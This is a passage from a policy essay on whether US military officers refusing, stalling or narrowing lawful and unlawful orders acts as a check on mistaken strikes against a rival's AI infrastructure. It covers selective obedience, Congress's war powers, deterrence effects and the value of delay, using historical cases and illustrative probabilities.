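Refusal reduces the number of attacks, but a quarter of those that go ahead are still mistaken. A review for factual errors does better on both counts, though it misses two of the five mistakes.

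Refusing at random could still be worthwhile. In this example, officers stop three justified attacks for every mistaken one, so refusing does more good than harm only if a mistaken attack is more than three times as bad as failing to carry out a justified one. Someone who most fears war between nuclear powers might well accept that weighting, but someone who thinks a rival's superintelligence could end in catastrophe would not. Under civilian control, elected leaders are supposed to make this judgment.

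The assumption that officers refuse both kinds of order at the same rate may be a little too pessimistic, because a rushed order with thin evidence is more likely both to be mistaken and to raise legal doubts. But a lawyer can also find less to question in a false report that a building is a military computing center, if it's written without caveats, than in an honest report full of them.

### Selective obedience

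If officers came to see themselves as a check on bad decisions, they might resist lawful orders too. In *Crisis of Command*, Brooks, Golby and Urben (2021) argued that this had already begun, and that presidents had to deal with a military that "selectively implements executive guidance".

Their examples involve pressure and delay more than open disobedience. In 1993 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped block President Clinton from letting gay people serve openly. President Obama complained that his generals had boxed him in over Afghanistan, where they signaled they would accept nothing less than an aggressive counterinsurgency campaign. President Trump ordered withdrawals from Afghanistan and Syria but eventually backed off when military leaders told him the withdrawals couldn't be done and would harm national security.

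In the cases from Afghanistan and Syria, the officers wanted to send more troops or keep them there longer, so giving officers more discretion might not prevent attacks. A general convinced that a rival's AI would bring disaster might stall an order to call off a strike, or give the president only options that included a strike.

Brooks and colleagues also blame politicians who encourage insubordination when it suits them. During the Obama administration, at least one member of Congress suggested that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs should resign in protest over the campaign against the Islamic State. Under Trump, many Democrats cheered on generals who resisted him. In August 2020, two retired Army officers urged General Mark Milley to remove Trump if he lost the election and refused to leave office. One of them, Paul Yingling, had defended civilian control against Andrew Milburn's case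 for disobedience ten years earlier.

Party loyalty makes this more dangerous. In 1976 most senior officers did not identify with a political party, but nearly three-quarters of those surveyed at war colleges from 2017 to 2020 did. That makes it more plausible that officers, like the civilians in YouGov's poll, would judge an order partly by which president gave it.

Schake (2021), in *The Process Is Working*, disputes that civilian control has broken down. Some writers defend a degree of selective disobedience as part of good command. As War on the Rocks summarizes their argument, an officer should pursue the purpose of an order even if that means changing or ignoring a specific task. This is sensible when a bridge is gone and troops have to cross elsewhere. It is harder to apply to an attack on a data center, because the officer may doubt the president's purpose of stopping the rival.

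Brooks and colleagues accept that senior officers generally follow orders and avoid overt insubordination. They are worried about officers who limit the options or work slowly, and who can still truthfully say that they have never refused an order. The common reply that American officers refuse orders so rarely that the danger is theoretical has some merit, but it does not address this concern. Refusing an order to commit a crime is also not selective obedience.

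Public argument about illegal orders could also blur the distinction between unlawful orders and unwise ones. *General dissent* (2020) criticizes retired generals and admirals who objected when the government positioned active-duty troops for possible use against civil disorder. It argues that even if they thought the move was a bad idea or contrary to the spirit of the Constitution, that did not make it illegal, and that their statements could "muddle the minds of troops" on a lawful mission. Similarly, an officer who repeatedly heard that any attack on AI infrastructure would be a crime might refuse, during a war, to strike a data center the enemy was using to select targets.

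The American Mind insists that officers are not "a priestly order of legal discernment" and that voters are the final judges of elected leaders. This argument is persuasive about policy, but it goes too far if it means that officers should not judge legality at all, because a court-martial can convict them for obeying a patently unlawful order.

### VanLandingham's warning about Congress

Politicians who hope that the military will stop an illegal war may feel less need to stop it themselves. VanLandingham calls the military "a firewall made of parchment" between Congress and the White House. She argues that Congress put it in that position by failing for decades to use its own war powers, and that expecting officers to make up for this "corrodes civilian control".

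She treats civilian control as shared between the president and Congress. If Congress gives up its share, the president has most of the control, and officers who obey him no longer serve both branches. If they resist him, unelected officers, rather than the elected legislature, decide whether the country goes to war.

She also warns that relying on disobedience politicizes obedience. When one party calls an order unlawful and the other calls it lawful, an officer appears to take a side whether he obeys or refuses. An order to bomb a Chinese data center would probably divide the parties this way, and the evidence would be secret.

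The military has been a weak barrier in practice. VanLandingham notes that it did not resist orders for the January 2026 raid on Venezuela, which Congress had not authorized. She would prefer that Congress act before any order is given, by withholding money when presidents bypass it, passing a ban on wars against allies with veto-proof majorities, and narrowing the 2001 law that authorized force after the September 11 attacks.

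It is hard to prove that trust in the military makes Congress passive. Members have other reasons to avoid votes on war, and both chambers voted against the Iran war in June, three months after she wrote. But her argument is strongest for a surprise attack on an AI project, because Congress could act only beforehand. It could, for example, forbid spending on preventive strikes against another nuclear power without congressional approval. A commander ordered to launch such a strike could then cite a specific statute, although the president's lawyers might call it unconstitutional.

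### How fear of refusal can make mistakes more likely

A president who expects resistance can choose officers who won't resist. If each of the four irreplaceable officers in the first example refuses with probability 0.05 instead of 0.3, the chance that they block the attack falls from 76 percent to about 19 percent. Because the president filled the posts beforehand, he does not have to dismiss anyone during the crisis.

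There is no proof that recent removals of senior officers had this purpose, but the suspicion can still affect how officers behave. In June 2026, General Charles Brown, whom Trump dismissed as chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2025, spoke about officers whom the Pentagon had struck from promotion lists or pushed into retirement. "What is starting to happen now, it is not about merit," he said, according to Gordon's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *Former Top General Warns the Military Is Being Politicized*. A retired general writing in The Bulwark's *Donald Trump, Gen. Kruse, and the Perils of Yes Men* thinks such removals show every other officer that rejecting the prevailing story could end their career.

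In October 2026, Baumgartner and colleagues, four retired officers, warned about fear of retaliation. Most of what they wanted to protect, such as candid advice, comes well before an officer refuses an order. An officer who is afraid to say that the intelligence looks weak is unlikely to defy the president a week later.

The pressure to keep quiet is older than this administration. War on the Rocks describes advice that new generals and admirals commonly receive, such as "be a team player" and "stay in your lane", and argues that it discourages useful criticism. An air commander who followed this advice might not ask whether China could resume AI training at another site, since that is a question for the intelligence staff.

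Retired officers have more freedom to speak, but few use it. In *General Officers and Speaking Truth to Power, In Search of Courage* (NSL4A, 2026), the retired diplomat John Feeley counts only a small group, out of more than 7,000 retired senior officers, who have spoken publicly about how Trump and Hegseth have led. He sees the silence as part of a wider American cowardice. Some of it may be principle, because Brooks and colleagues want retired officers to stay out of partisan politics. Admiral William McRaven, a former special operations commander, has spoken out. PBS News' *Retired Adm. McRaven warns against politicizing America's military* (2026) describes an essay in which he gives a history of leaders who overestimated what military force could achieve politically. A president who believed that a few missiles could end China's AI program might be making that error, and serving officers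 would be the best people to correct it.

Suppose presidents consider ten attacks that would be mistakes, and officers who advise them frankly talk them out of five. If the officers obey every order, the other five attacks take place. Now suppose frightened officers talk presidents out of only two, but refuse 30 percent of the orders they receive, and nobody else carries out the refused orders. Of the eight attacks ordered, an average of 5.6 take place. With these invented numbers, officers who argue freely and always obey prevent more mistakes than officers who argue less and sometimes refuse.

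Leaders who distrust their officers can also tell them less. In July 2026 Cohen reported that the Pentagon and Central Command were using special classification powers to withhold even basic planning details about Iran from other parts of the military. One anonymous source said leaders would do this only if they were "bizarrely paranoid that we won't follow your orders" or did not trust their own officers. The source was guessing at motives, and leaders may have wanted only to prevent leaks or embarrassment. But if fear of refusal led a president to involve very few people in planning an attack on an AI campus, fewer analysts would have a chance to notice that the file on the site was out of date.

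### Deterrence and the danger of a misread delay

Threats to disable a rival's AI project, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, deter only if the rival expects somebody to carry them out. Suppose Chinese leaders see an 80 percent chance that an American president would order a strike if they crossed a red line. If they also believe that four officers whom the president cannot replace would block the order 76 percent of the time, they would put the chance of a strike at only about 19 percent. If they instead believe that the decision rests with a single post and the president can replace anyone in it who refuses, their estimate would be about 79 percent.

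Refusal can badly weaken deterrence only if it is also a strong check on attacks. Critics who say that a president could easily bypass a reluctant general can't consistently claim that the same general destroys the credibility of the country's threats. But deterrence depends on what the rival believes, and Chinese leaders might overestimate American disobedience after watching a public argument about illegal orders. They might then go ahead with a project they would otherwise have slowed, and face a strike they had not expected. They would probably worry about American cyber operations as much as before, since an intelligence agency could carry those out without military personnel.

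A refusal during a crisis could also lead China to misread American intentions. By the time a commander refuses, ships and aircraft may already be in position, and China may be watching them. If nothing happens for a day while the president finds a replacement, Chinese leaders would have to guess why. They might conclude that the threat was a bluff and continue AI training. They might think the United States was making final preparations, and attack first or move their chips. If they learned about the refusal, they might decide that American command was breaking down and that they had a brief opportunity.

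The closest real case, General Milley's October 2020 call to reassure his Chinese counterpart, suggests that this danger is serious but manageable. But such a call would be much harder to make after a refusal, because the president might still intend to attack. An officer who told China that no attack was coming would be either deceiving it or undermining the president. Ordering forces to hold their positions could reduce the risk, but the only officials who could give that order would be busy with the dispute.

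### Does the prospect of refusal make leaders more careful?

Leaders may prepare orders more carefully because officers might refuse them, even if officers almost never do. This is probably the best argument for publicizing the duty. A secretary of defense who expects a commander to ask whether a building is a military objective has a reason to find out before giving the order. This influence goes unrecorded, so the rarity of refusals does not prove that the duty is useless.

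There is stronger evidence that leaders seek legal cover than that they seek better facts. Admiral Boyce got a legal assurance before the invasion of Iraq, and the Trump administration got a legal opinion on the boat strikes, but the search for legal cover did not lead to better intelligence in either case. Britain went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have, and Pentagon officials still did not know the identity of everyone on the boats.

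A legal opinion approving a mistaken attack may make it easier to carry out, because each officer who sees the opinion has less reason to ask questions. It would help more if officers asked about the facts behind the opinion. A commander could ask when analysts last confirmed that the data center did military work, what evidence would change their minds, and whether anyone had disagreed. Asking such questions avoids both extremes that worry Shulkitas, who calls a force that will execute anything "a disaster waiting for a bad order" and fears one that refuses too quickly just as much.

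### What a delay can reveal

A refusal that fails to stop an attack can still delay it. In the example with one post and four candidates, officers block the attack only 0.8 percent of the time, but there is a 30 percent chance that the first officer refuses and the president has to find another. Finding one may take hours or a day, during which someone may discover that the order is mistaken.

Unlike a refusal on legal grounds, delay can stop mistaken attacks while letting justified ones go ahead. Of the 20 orders in the earlier example, refusals would delay six on average, including 1.5 mistaken ones. If the extra time exposed half of those mistakes, it would prevent an average of 0.75 mistaken attacks. The 4.5 justified attacks would still take place, but late, and some might fail because the rival had finished its model or moved its equipment. If the delay caused more than one in six of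 the justified attacks to fail, it would stop more justified attacks than mistaken ones.

The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly someone could find the error. At Minab, current satellite images would have been enough. Checking whether a data center still hosts military work might take a few days, since cloud companies can move that work without any visible change to the building. Working out whether a rival is close to an intelligence recursion could take weeks, if outsiders can do it at all, so a general's refusal that gained one day would help very little.

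Officers can gain this time without refusing the order. A commander can lawfully ask for analysts to recheck the intelligence and keep preparing the strike while they do, and the secretary of defense can agree without being embarrassed or losing a general. If the secretary says no, the commander knows that the order rests on old information and can tell the president.
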